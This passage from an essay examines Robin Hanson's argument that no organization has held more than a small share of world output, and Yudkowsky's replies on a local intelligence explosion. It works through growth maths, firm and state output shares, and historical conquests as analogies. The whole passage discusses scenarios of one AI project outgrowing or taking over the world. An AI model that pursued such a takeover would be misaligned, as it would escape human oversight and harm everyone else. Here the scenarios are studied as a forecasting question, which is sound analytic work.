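# The largest share of world output ever held by one organization, as an argument against a local intelligence explosion

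## Hanson's claim and the argument built on it

No firm, state project or other organization has ever accounted for more than a small part of what the world produces. The argument from the largest share of world output concludes from this that one small artificial intelligence (AI) project is unlikely to outgrow everybody else put together. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher, has made versions of the argument since 2008. His main opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who sees strong reason to expect that one small project will outgrow everybody else.

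The two men argued the matter on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, between June and December 2008. They debated again in June 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. The institute later published both rounds as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

### A local explosion and a fast-growing world

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which a machine that is better than people at designing machines designs a still better one, which does the same in turn. Yudkowsky, who credits the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, disagrees with Hanson about whether the loop would be local. In a local intelligence explosion, or "foom" in the slang of the debate, one initially small AI project becomes, within days to months, more capable than the rest of the world combined.

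Hanson laid out the steps of a local intelligence explosion in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book on an economy of brain emulations (software copies of particular human brains). Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the passage at length in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In this scenario, a small team with tiny resources on a world scale finds a big improvement to its AI system's architecture, meaning the software's overall design rather than the knowledge it contains. The team and the AI then quickly find several related improvements, which make the system better than the entire rest of the world, including other AIs, at innovation, theft, or some mix of the two. The system uses these abilities to gather resources until it outweighs the rest of the world economy.

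Hanson usually describes the intelligence explosion as taking a weekend or a few weeks, but Yudkowsky wrote in December 2008 that his argument would still hold if it took two years.

Hanson accepts that the whole world economy could grow rapidly, which is different from a local intelligence explosion. In *AI Risk, Again* (March 2023), he expected a transition of roughly a decade, some time in the next few centuries, after which the world economy might double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. AI was his leading candidate for the cause. At Jane Street he had given an example of such growth without a local winner. If emulated brains ran twenty times faster than human ones, but no team could run them more cheaply than its rivals, the economy would grow much faster without any team pulling ahead.

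On 18 November 2008, Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI, as opposed to an emulation, would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%", which is Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky's view. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* reported in March 2023 that Hanson also gave less than 1% to a narrower event, a fast AI takeoff that ends the world. Hanson has never treated odds that low as a reason to ignore the danger. He told the Jane Street audience that somebody should be working on it and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate.

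The motion that evening, as Hanson recorded it four days later, was that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world". A first mover is the group that has a new way of growing before others do. Yudkowsky spoke for the motion and Hanson against. The audience favored it by 45 to 40 beforehand and rejected it by 33 to 32 afterwards, when many more people were undecided. The motion concerned how much of the world first movers would control after the change, which is not the same as their share of output. The first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions were also peoples and regions, and Hanson's claim about single organizations appears elsewhere in his writing.

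### What Hanson has claimed, and when

Hanson opened the main exchange in November 2008 with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to improve a set of tools that help improve one another, keep the gains to itself, and expand suddenly once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s, aiming to use better tools to make better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson granted that small teams had sometimes suddenly gained disproportionate power, but he could recall no case in which the power came from tools improving one another.

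By June 2011 Hanson was claiming that it had been "very rare" for any one place to have an advantage in technology large enough for anything like taking over the world. He turned to the size of firms in February 2019, in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, which recalled that Marx and Engels had expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms running everything, and that many intellectuals found this plausible. By his account, most scholars today do not think that unregulated firms would grow huge, because a firm without some special reason to be big tends to work better small. Hanson thought that people worried about AI were repeating the old error of overestimating how easily giants form.

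Hanson came closest to stating the claim in March 2023. In *AI Risk, Again*, he bases his forecast on a historical pattern in which ventures and innovations have been "consistently small compared to the world economy". That month he also told Hanania that any one organization is "typically a small part of the entire world", and that cities and firms do not take over the world just because they can grow.

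Hanson does not give a percentage in any of these texts for the largest share of world output that one organization has held. He gives rough shares for growth transitions, such as an even split between the first farmers and the locals who copied them, but otherwise uses words like "small" and "very rare". The numerical form of the claim is therefore a reconstruction, though a reasonable one, because Hanson does think of capability in these terms. When Yudkowsky pressed him in December 2008 on what was supposed to grow, he answered that he meant total capacity to do things, "something like economic product", since that seemed the simplest overall measure. But he has not proposed a particular ceiling or based the argument on one.

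### The argument in four premises

World output is the value of all final goods and services that the world produces in a year. With that as the yardstick, the argument runs:

1. No organization has ever held more than a small fraction of world output.
2. A local intelligence explosion requires one small project to outgrow everyone else combined.
3. Past organizations and past bursts of growth are a fair comparison for an AI project.
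4. Nothing known about AI is strong enough to overturn that record.

If all four hold, a local intelligence explosion is improbable, though Hanson says that it is logically possible and that nothing we know rules it out.

The requirement that a project outgrow everyone else is less simple than it sounds, because a project's share of world output, its share of the world's innovation, and its power over others can differ. In the *Age of Em* version, the project's decisive advantage is in innovation or theft, and it gains resources as a result. A project could in principle lead the world in AI research for some weeks while selling almost nothing, or seize resources it never produced. If capability means economic output, Premise 2 is close to true by definition. If it means the power to compel others, the record of output shares is only indirect evidence about the premise, and Hanson's own remark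 about small teams with disproportionate power becomes a difficulty for the argument.

### Base rates and the choice of comparison

The comparison with the past in premise 3 is an example of what forecasters call the outside view. In a 2017 post reprinted in *Our Future*, Arjun Panickssery's online collection of Hanson's essays, Hanson describes it as guessing that future events will be like similar past ones. The past cases a forecaster chooses as comparable are the reference class, and the frequency of the event among them is the base rate. The forecaster starts from the base rate and adjusts the estimate only as far as the details of the new case justify.

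The base rate then depends on which class of cases is used. If the class is every firm that has ever traded, there are millions of cases and none outgrew the world, so the rate is very low. If it is the sudden, lasting rises in the growth rate of human capacity, Hanson counts three (the arrival of humans, farming and industry), which are too few for a very precise forecast either way. He conceded this in February 2013, when he called what these events provide a "useful, if weak, data-driven prior", a prior being the probability one holds before looking at the particulars.

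Yudkowsky objected to the method. In a post of November 2008 he sorted forecasting problems by how well anyone understands their causes. An engineer can calculate the path of the first moon rocket before launch because each part is precisely predictable. For problems that come out of "a barrel of causally similar problems", such as how late a building project will run, he agreed that the outside view beats detailed reasoning. For something new, where the underlying causes change, he expected the outside view to break down into arguments over which cases count as similar. He thought the best available method there was the "weak inside view", which means picturing the causal process and drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the support is lopsided. His example was Moore's Law, the steady growth in the computing power of chips. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at human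 speed, so he would not extend it past the arrival of minds that think a million times faster, however long it had held. He later complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps offering its favorite analogy and nobody examines the mechanism.

Hanson answered in 2013 that some categories deserve more trust than others. Economists have spent decades testing ideas about what speeds and slows the growth of large, broadly capable systems, whereas Yudkowsky had made up most of his categories for the occasion. That is a fair reason to begin with the economists' categories. It does not settle whether a machine that redesigns itself belongs in their data, or answer Yudkowsky's point about changed causes. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who says this case is different, and premise 4 is about that burden.

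### How fast a small project would have to grow

If a project starts with a share *s* of world output, the ratio of its output to everyone else's is s/(1 − s). If the project then grows at a continuous rate *g* and the rest of the world at a rate *w*, this ratio is multiplied by e^((g − w)t) after a time *t*. The project's output equals the rest of the world's when the ratio reaches 1, which takes log₂((1 − s)/s) doublings of the ratio.

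World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so a project with a millionth of it produces just over $100 million. To reach half of world output, the project has to double about 20 times relative to everyone else, which over six weeks means doubling about every two days.

| Starting share of world output | Relative doublings needed to reach one half | Time per doubling, over six weeks | Time per doubling, over two years |
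|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 19.9 | 2.1 days | 37 days |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 3.2 days | 55 days |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.3 days | 110 days |
| 10% | 3.2 | 13 days | 230 days |

The world economy doubles every fifteen years, so the rest of the world grows by only about half of one percent in six weeks, and *w* hardly matters on these timescales. The project in the top row would be doubling some 2,600 times as fast as the world economy. Yudkowsky's two-year version still requires doubling about 150 times as fast.

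Hanson's own estimate in December 2008 was steeper. He guessed that the scenario meant over twenty orders of magnitude of growth in capability, "or sixty doublings", within roughly a week, which is about one doubling every three hours. He reasoned that the world's population is about ten orders of magnitude larger than one human, and that the AI would begin far below a single human. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had nanotechnology (manufacturing with molecular precision), and more after that. Two to six orders of magnitude is 6.6 to 20 doublings, the same range as the table's rows from 1% to a millionth, though he was measuring capability and not output.

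The project's share changes only if *g* and *w* differ. If AI makes the whole economy double every month, a project that also doubles every month keeps the same share. Hanson made this point in a July 2014 review, included in Panickssery's collection, of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom, a philosopher, argued in the book that one machine-intelligence project might well gain a decisive lead over all others, and he thought a takeoff lasting minutes to years more likely than one lasting decades. Hanson compared that with the fifteen years the world economy takes to double, and asked how one project could improve software so much faster than everyone else who was already trying. He agreed that better software helps to make better software. But if that feedback is nearly as strong outside the project as inside it, *g* and *w* rise together. He found no argument in the book for expecting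 a gap, only an assumption that readers would find it plausible.

A gap can open even when everyone's growth follows the same law, if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers this case. A country that starts ahead grows faster than the others and can end up with more than 99% of world output. The paper's main objection is that laggards may keep up by copying technology. For a project with a millionth of world output, size alone favors the rest of the world, so the project would need a different growth law to catch up. A contender that already held a tenth of world output would need only about three relative doublings to draw level with the rest of the world.

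## How much of world output one organization has held

Whether premise 1 is true depends on what counts as an organization's share. Walmart's sales equal about 0.6% of world output, but most of that money goes to its suppliers. The Soviet state directed most production in a country with almost a tenth of world output. At the height of the Second World War, the United States government spent about 15% of world output.

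### What counts as a share

The World Bank, whose figures appear in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), defines a country's output as the gross value added of all its producers, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. An organization's value added is its sales minus what it buys from others. A hypothetical firm that has $700 billion in sales and buys $500 billion of goods and services adds $200 billion, or 0.17% of a $120 trillion world economy. Dividing its sales by world output would give 0.58%, because sales include the value added by its suppliers. Shares calculated this way for every firm would add up to far more than 100%.

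Profit is what remains of a firm's value added after wages, interest, taxes and the cost of worn-out equipment. It shows how much the owners could spend on expansion, which matters for a project that is supposed to gather resources quickly, but it is a poor measure of how much the firm produces.

A company's market value does not measure its share of world output, because market value is a stock and output is a flow. Market value is the price at one moment of a claim on all the future profits that investors expect, whereas output is measured over a period. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI, became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025. That equals 4% of world output if output is measured over a year, and 50% if it is measured over a month.

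Confusing the two led to a popular claim that the Dutch East India Company was once worth nearly $8 trillion in modern money. The claim starts from a peak value of 78 million guilders. Even if that figure is right, it was less than half a year's output of the Dutch Republic, which produced about 1% of the world's goods and services. The same fraction of world output today would be at most about $640 billion.

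A state's share of world output could be measured by its territorial output or by its government spending. Territorial output is everything produced inside the borders, whoever produces it. Government spending is closer to what the state controls as an organization, but it includes pensions and other transfers, which pass money on to households, and purchases of things private firms made.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates and $210.3 trillion at purchasing power parity, which values the same haircut equally in Mumbai and Zurich. The World Bank's market-rate figure differs from the IMF's by less than 0.2%. The IMF's newest forecast for 2026, reproduced in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), is a little over $128 trillion at market rates. Firms pay and charge market prices,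 so the market-rate total is the better denominator for their shares. Using purchasing power parity would reduce the modern firms' shares by almost half.

### The largest firms

The usual source for older periods is Angus Maddison, an economic historian who estimated national outputs back to the year 1 in constant international dollars, which adjust for purchasing power. Each early entry below is a firm's share of its home economy multiplied by that economy's share of Maddison's world total, and is accurate to perhaps one significant figure. Each later entry is a figure from company accounts divided by the IMF's total for world output at market exchange rates.

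| Firm | Year | Measure | Amount | Share of world output | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch East India Company | Early 1700s | Sales in Europe | About 20 million guilders | About 0.1% | Company sales; Maddison |
| British East India Company | 1772–74 | Imports into England | £1.9 million a year | 0.1% or less | Customs records; Maddison |
| US Steel | 1902 | Sales | $561 million | 0.4% | Company accounts; Maddison |
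| US Steel | 1902 | Wages plus net earnings | $254 million | 0.2% | Company accounts; Maddison |
| General Motors | 1955 | Sales | $12.4 billion | 0.8% | Company accounts; Maddison |
| Saudi Aramco | 2022 | Sales and related income | $604 billion | 0.59% | Company accounts; IMF |
| Saudi Aramco | 2022 | Profit before tax | About $305 billion | 0.30% | Company accounts; IMF |
| Saudi Aramco | 2022 | Profit after tax | $161 billion | 0.16% | Company accounts; IMF |
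| Walmart | Year to January 2025 | Sales | $681 billion | 0.61% | Company accounts; IMF |
| Walmart | Year to January 2025 | Sales minus cost of goods | $169 billion | 0.15% | Company accounts; IMF |
| Amazon | 2025 | Sales | $717 billion | 0.61% | Company accounts; IMF |
| Nvidia | Year to January 2026 | Sales | $216 billion | 0.18% | Company accounts; IMF |
| Nvidia | Year to January 2026 | Profit after tax | $120 billion | 0.10% | Company accounts; IMF |

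Walmart and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, have nearly the same share by sales but very different shares by value added. Aramco pumps its product out of the ground and buys in relatively little, so its pre-tax profit alone is twice the most that Walmart could have added. Walmart's true value added is lower than the table's 0.15%, since the company also pays outsiders for electricity, transport and advertising.

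General Motors in 1955 had the largest share by sales, and its share is larger still when output is converted at market exchange rates instead of purchasing power. The United States had about 27% of world output by Maddison's purchasing-power estimates but nearly 40% at the market rates of the time. At market rates, General Motors' sales were therefore a little over 1% of world output. Roughly half of that went to suppliers, so the company's value added was about 0.5% of world output.

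English customs records rule out the claim, common online, that the British East India Company once handled half of the world's trade. The historian Ralph Davis tabulated these records in *English Foreign Trade, 1700–1774* (1962) and put imports from the East Indies at about 15% of England's total in the early 1770s. The company had a monopoly on that trade and did little business anywhere else. It could have handled half of world trade only if the whole world traded less than a third as much as England did.

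The British company was also a government. It collected the taxes of Bengal from 1765, and by 1820 it ruled much of India, which produced about 16% of world output in Maddison's data. If it had ruled all of India and taken a tenth of everything produced there, its revenue would still have been only 1.6% of world output. Its trade amounted to a thousandth of the world economy or less, yet it came to govern a territory many times its own economic size.

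### The AI companies in 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is growing faster than any firm in the table. It told investors that its sales for July to September were $16.8 billion (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026), up 1,127% on the same quarter a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*, 2026). By the end of October its run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), or 0.06% of world output by sales. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had sales of about $13 billion in 2025, or 0.01%.

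Anthropic's third-quarter sales, at an annual rate, were only about 0.05% of world output, but a 12-fold rise in a year means a doubling about every 100 days. A firm at that level would have to double 11 times relative to everyone else to equal their combined output, which would take three years at 100 days per doubling. Yudkowsky's two-year version of the explosion would need a doubling every 67 days from the same start, so the gap in speed is smaller than one might expect from the history of firms.

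There are good reasons not to project that line forward. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, cites a warning in the company's filing that growth may slow sharply. The figures are also for sales, not value added. 24/7 Wall St. also reports an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, though Dina notes that the company was profitable on an adjusted basis. A firm with an operating loss has value added below the sum of its wage bill and depreciation, and for Anthropic that sum must be far below $16.8 billion.

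Much of the rest goes to computing. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that is over $100 billion a year, more than its current run rate. This money buys the output of chipmakers, builders and power companies, so Anthropic would be directing a good deal of production that other companies carry out.

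Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are building data centers on a huge scale, but their capital spending is not a measure of their output. When Amazon buys an Nvidia chip, the value added belongs to Nvidia and its suppliers. Adding Amazon's purchase to Nvidia's sale would count the chip twice.

### A threshold no firm has reached

Some AI researchers have planned for the possibility of a much larger firm. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI firms promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. A firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

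"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a firm that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, or 1.9% of world output, which is assumed to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm would owe 1% of its profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, plus 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488 billion a year.

O'Keefe and colleagues call such profits "unprecedented" and compare the donations with past corporate giving, but they do not compare the profits with those of past firms. Aramco's 2022 profit was in the 1% bracket and was less than a sixth of the amount needed to reach the 20% bracket. To reach that bracket in 2026, a firm would need to earn about $1.28 trillion in a year, eight times what Aramco made. Profits have therefore exceeded 0.1% of world output before, but profits above 1% would be unprecedented, as O'Keefe and colleagues say. They treat profits above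 1% as an unlikely event worth insuring against, and for their cost estimate they suppose, "optimistically", that a firm has a 1% chance of earning them by 2060.

### Why firms have stayed small

Marx and Engels would have found these shares surprisingly low, since they expected the monopolists of each industry to merge into a few giants. No firm has come close to that size in the century and a half since. The Soviet economy did resemble a single giant firm, but it arose through revolution rather than mergers.

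Hanson's explanation, in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, draws on the make-or-buy decision. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main business, or when it is hard to write a workable contract with an outsider. Otherwise, it usually does better to buy. The measure used here is value added, which excludes whatever a firm buys from others. Walmart can therefore sell $681 billion of goods and still have modest value added, because other firms make the goods.

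Hanson lists several things that push technology firms to be larger than efficiency requires, including patent pools, the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them. He argues that anyone who fears giant AI firms should start by removing these.

This explanation could fail for AI, since it rests on the difficulty of coordinating people. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and one of the critics Hanson quotes, argued that if many AI services need similar faculties, it will probably be more efficient to unify them in one system. If so, firms could make much more of what they now buy, and a single firm could absorb work that thousands of firms now do. Hanson replied that AI researchers too readily assume that past patterns in software and business will not apply. He noted that the degree of integration has often changed in particular kinds of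 system, but that such changes are weak evidence about integration of the world as a whole. His warning is fair given the evidence so far, although Ngo's point concerns an obstacle that no earlier firm could remove.

### What states have produced and spent

The shares of states are of another order altogether.

| State | Year | Measure | Share of world output | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qing China | 1820 | Output within borders | 33% | Maddison |
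| Britain and India | 1870 | Output within borders | 21% | Maddison |
| Soviet Union | 1950 | Output within borders | 9.6% | Maddison |
| Soviet Union | 1973 | Output within borders | 9.4% | Maddison |
| United States | 1944 | Output within borders | 32–38% | Maddison |
| US federal government | 1944 | Spending | 14–16% | Federal budget tables; Maddison |
| US federal government | 2025 | Spending | About 6% | Federal budget tables; IMF |
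| United States | 2026 | Output within borders | About 25% | Voronoi |
| China | 2026 | Output within borders | About 17% | Voronoi |

China produced a third of world output in 1820, but this is not a decisive counterexample to premise 1, because the Qing court did not run the Chinese economy. Hundreds of millions of peasants did, mostly working for themselves. If the state collected 5% of China's output in taxes, its budget was under 2% of world output. Control over the British Empire's economy was even looser. Britain and India produced 21% of world output in 1870, and the other colonies would add a little more, but no single office in London directed what they produced. Britain's central government spent less than a tenth of British output, which was less than 1% of world output.

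The Soviet Union is harder to dismiss as an example. The state owned almost all industry, and a central planning agency set production targets for it. Collective farms, private garden plots and a large black market weakened that control, and managers routinely misled the planners about what their factories could produce. Even so, this was the closest modern history has come to one organization producing a tenth of world output. It kept roughly that share for a quarter of a century, growing only about as fast as the rest of the world.

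Maddison puts American output in 1944 at about $1.7 trillion in 1990 dollars. He gives no world total for that year, but world output was about $4.5 trillion in 1940 and $5.3 trillion in 1950, which puts the American share between 32% and 38%. Federal spending was about 43% of American output, or 14% to 16% of world output. If America produced half of world output in 1945, as is often claimed, the federal share would be about a fifth.

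This is the largest recorded share for a single organization with one budget and one chief executive, but it is a share of spending. Private firms such as General Motors and Ford built most of the tanks and aircraft, and the government's own value added was mainly the pay of its soldiers and officials.

The federal government's share also grew quickly. In 1940 the government spent about a tenth of US output, which was about a fifth of the world's, so its share was about 2%. That share reached 15% four years later, after about three doublings, or one every 16 months. The government did this by taxing, borrowing and giving orders within an existing economy. A small AI project could not grow that way unless it first gained power over a state.

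### Where "a small fraction" holds

For private firms, premise 1 holds on every legitimate measure. The largest have had sales of at most around 1% of world output, value added of about half that, and profits of less than 0.2%. The premise also holds for state-owned companies such as Aramco. For governments, it holds only in ordinary times, and only if 6% counts as small. It fails for the American government in 1944, measured by spending, and for the Soviet Union, if the whole planned economy counts as one organization. It fails most clearly if a state is credited with all the output within its borders, but a territory is not an organization in the sense Hanson's argument needs.

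The exceptions give little support to the idea that a small project could outgrow the world, since none of them started small and grew large through its own production. They are more relevant to a state project. A firm with 0.4% of world output needs eight doublings relative to the rest of the world to match its combined output, while a government that commands 15% needs only two and a half.

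## Whether earlier growth transitions and conquests are fair comparisons

An AI project can be compared with past firms and states, but Hanson relies more on the three growth transitions: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In June 2008 he argued that the first movers had gained less each time. His critics prefer other precedents, such as the rise of humans over other species and the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where small forces took control of societies with far greater output than their own.

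### What first movers gained

According to Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, farming populations doubled about every 900 years, and world output since the Industrial Revolution has come to double about every 15 years. Growth sped up some 250-fold and then some 60-fold, and each transition took less time than one doubling at the earlier growth rate. After another jump of that size, the world economy would double every week to month.

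*History of Transition Inequality*, a blog post of the same month, gives evidence about who benefited. Early humans displaced nearly all their rivals. Everyone now alive seems to descend from a few thousand people at most, and later waves of migrants out of Africa almost completely replaced earlier ones. The first farmers had a smaller advantage. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers contributed about 20–50% of the later population, and the rest came from locals who learned to farm in time to survive.

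For industry, Hanson started from an estimate that Western Europe had about 18% of the world's population in 1500. He thought it unlikely that more than half of the people alive today descend from those Western Europeans, and concluded that they had gained less than "a relative factor of 2.5" in descendants. Half divided by 18% is about 2.8. The 18% is also doubtful, because Maddison's estimates give Western Europe about 13% of world population in 1500 and about 18% of world output. Hanson may have used the output figure by mistake. Starting from 13% raises the limit to 3.8, still a modest gain over five centuries.

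Hanson conceded that Western Europeans had gained more in GDP than in descendants. By Maddison's estimates, Western Europe together with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand roughly tripled its share of world output, from about 18% in 1500 to about 57% in 1950. The share of Britain, where industry began, rose from 3% in 1700 to 9% in 1870 and was back to about 3% by 2000.

Whether first movers gained less from industry than from farming depends on the measure. The first farmers' share of the later population, 20–50%, is no higher than Hanson's maximum of half for Western Europeans. The farmers did better only in how much they grew, because they began as a much smaller group. A commenter on Hanson's post objected that the inequality that matters is in power, and on that measure the industrial first movers did very well. The economic historian Philip Hoffman estimates that Europeans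 had conquered 84% of the globe by 1914. But they did so as rival states, and none of them came close to ruling the rest.

### Why the advantage might have shrunk

A day later, in *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson suggested three causes. One is that a doubling now spans fewer generations. If a first mover's lead lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling time, the leaders now have fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else. Assuming 25-year generations, the doubling time was 10,000 generations for hunter-gatherers and 36 for farmers, and it is less than one for industry.

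Better sharing of information is another cause. When groups cannot learn from each other, a new technique spreads only as the people who have it replace the people who don't. When others can copy it, they survive and share in the gains. Hanson's third cause is interdependence. Britain needed the rest of Western Europe as suppliers, customers and sources of ideas, so it gained little relative to its neighbors, while Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders. As trade connects larger parts of the world, it becomes harder for a small group to displace the others. Hanson expected only moderate inequality from the next transition, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

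Hanson admitted that the argument from generations is sensitive to how long a generation lasts, and this is a serious problem when the argument is applied to AI. If the economy doubled every month, a program that can copy itself in an hour would have about 720 generations each time the economy doubled, far more than the farmers had, which would reverse the trend. Hanson considered the other two causes relatively robust, but they apply to AI only if rival projects can learn from the leader and the leader still needs those projects.

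### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky also looked to the arrival of humans, but he compared humans with other species. In his post *Surprised by Brains* (November 2008), two observers who have never seen intelligence argue about what the first humans will achieve. The Skeptic argues that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. He also argues that, by the law of comparative advantage, humans should gain from trading even with animals that are worse at everything. The Believer, who turned out to be right, answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything the chimpanzee can offer in return is worth. Yudkowsky wrote that AI would not arrive the way humans did, and that his main aim was to show how surprising intelligence would have seemed beforehand.

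Hanson replied under the post that chimpanzees lost because they could not copy whatever made humans special. Useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so that advantage could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, ideas also spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited what any first mover gains. Yudkowsky answered that even if AIs traded improvements with one another, a human could not install a better cortical algorithm. Hanson then asked again why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the other AIs.

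Yudkowsky's answer explains how machines as a group could leave people behind, but a local explosion requires one project to leave the other AI projects behind too. At Jane Street, he argued that AI projects resembled separate species because each wrote most of its own code and took little from the others. If he is right, a rival laboratory can fairly be compared to the chimpanzee, but laboratories that can readily copy one another are more like the locals who took up farming.

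Even in the human case, many separate bands spread over tens of thousands of years, and no single organization directed them.

### When the causes of growth change

Yudkowsky's objection to extending Moore's Law past the arrival of faster minds also applies to growth transitions. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky compared the problem to one that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, called the Phillips curve, while the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed tolerated more inflation to lower unemployment, firms and workers began to expect rising prices, and the curve, which had held only under the old policy, shifted. Yudkowsky likewise expected the growth curves of the human era to fail once machines do the research.

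This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of how fast the economy will grow, but a weaker reason to expect one project to capture that growth, since better machine researchers could speed up everyone at once.

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, a February 2010 post, Yudkowsky contrasted AI with a case where the outside view works well. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, but they finished one day before, which is when they said they usually finished. Growth transitions are few, and they differ from one another far more than a student's essays do.

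The same post gives examples of "reference class tennis". If forced to play, Yudkowsky would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the start of human design. Another writer had grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Yudkowsky pointed out that whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their favorite cases.

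Hanson protested under the post that he had never treated his projection as the end of the discussion. In *Foom Debate, Again* (February 2013), he drew three lessons from the record, which he considered weak: jumps in growth are very rare, each one spread its gains more equally than the last, and better ways of sharing innovations seem to have been the main cause. He granted that machines able to redesign their own minds would be something new. But he argued that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over a few million years, and growth had jumped only three times, so one more would probably not set off a foom. That reasoning treats self-redesign as a typical factor unless there is good evidence that it is special, and the two men disagree about whether it is.

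### How the choice of class sets the number

Laplace's rule of succession uses an event's past record to estimate the chance that it will happen in the next case. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, one considers every frequency from 0 to 1 equally likely.

| Reference class | Cases | Takeovers | Chance in the next case |
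|---|---|---|---|
| Growth transitions, counting no takeovers | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Growth transitions, counting humans as a takeover | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| Origin of life and rise of human design | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| Leading organizations in history | 100 | 0 | About 1% |

The choice of 100 organizations is arbitrary. Listing 1,000 instead would lower the answer to 0.1%, even though nothing about AI would have changed.

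The 1% in the last row is also easy to misread, because it is the chance that a single organization succeeds. By the same rule, the chance that at least one of the next hundred succeeds is 100/201, or about 50%. Hardly anyone would accept that figure, which suggests the rule is of little use here. With so few relevant cases, the result depends mostly on the starting assumption.

### What the absence of takeovers can show

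A stronger, Bayesian objection is that the record is not evidence at all. Suppose that only self-improving AI can cause a takeover. Then people who expect a local explosion and people who don't will agree that no takeover should have happened before such AI existed. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis after seeing the evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too. Someone who gave a local explosion a 10% chance before looking at history should still give it about 10%.

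The objection depends on AI being the only route to a takeover. If a takeover is expected for a more general reason, such as that a group whose tools improve one another will pull away from everyone else, then earlier groups such as Engelbart's team would also have had some chance of taking over. If such a theory implied a 20% chance of a takeover in each of the three transitions, the chance of seeing none would be 0.8³, or 51%, compared with nearly 100% if such takeovers do not happen. A 10% credence in the theory would then fall to about 5%.

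So the record counts against the idea that large innovations usually stay with whoever finds them first. It has much less bearing on Yudkowsky's argument, which depends on a machine redesigning its own mind.

### Small forces that took large societies

Premise 2, that a small project must outgrow everyone else combined, has a separate weakness. In March 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, challenged the idea that taking over the world requires more power than the rest of the world has. He offered three conquests from the early 1500s as counterexamples, though he stressed that he was not a historian.

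Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. In 1520 the inhabitants revolted and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and took the city. Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, puts the empire's population at about 6 million and the original Spanish force at about 400, or one soldier for every 15,000 inhabitants.

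Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor in an ambush and gave orders through him. He later killed the emperor and ruled through puppets. Spanish control was not complete until 1572. Afonso de Albuquerque, commanding about a thousand Portuguese at a time, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from 1506 to control its trade. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque completed this plan by 1513, but that is an overstatement, because he failed to capture Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, that year.

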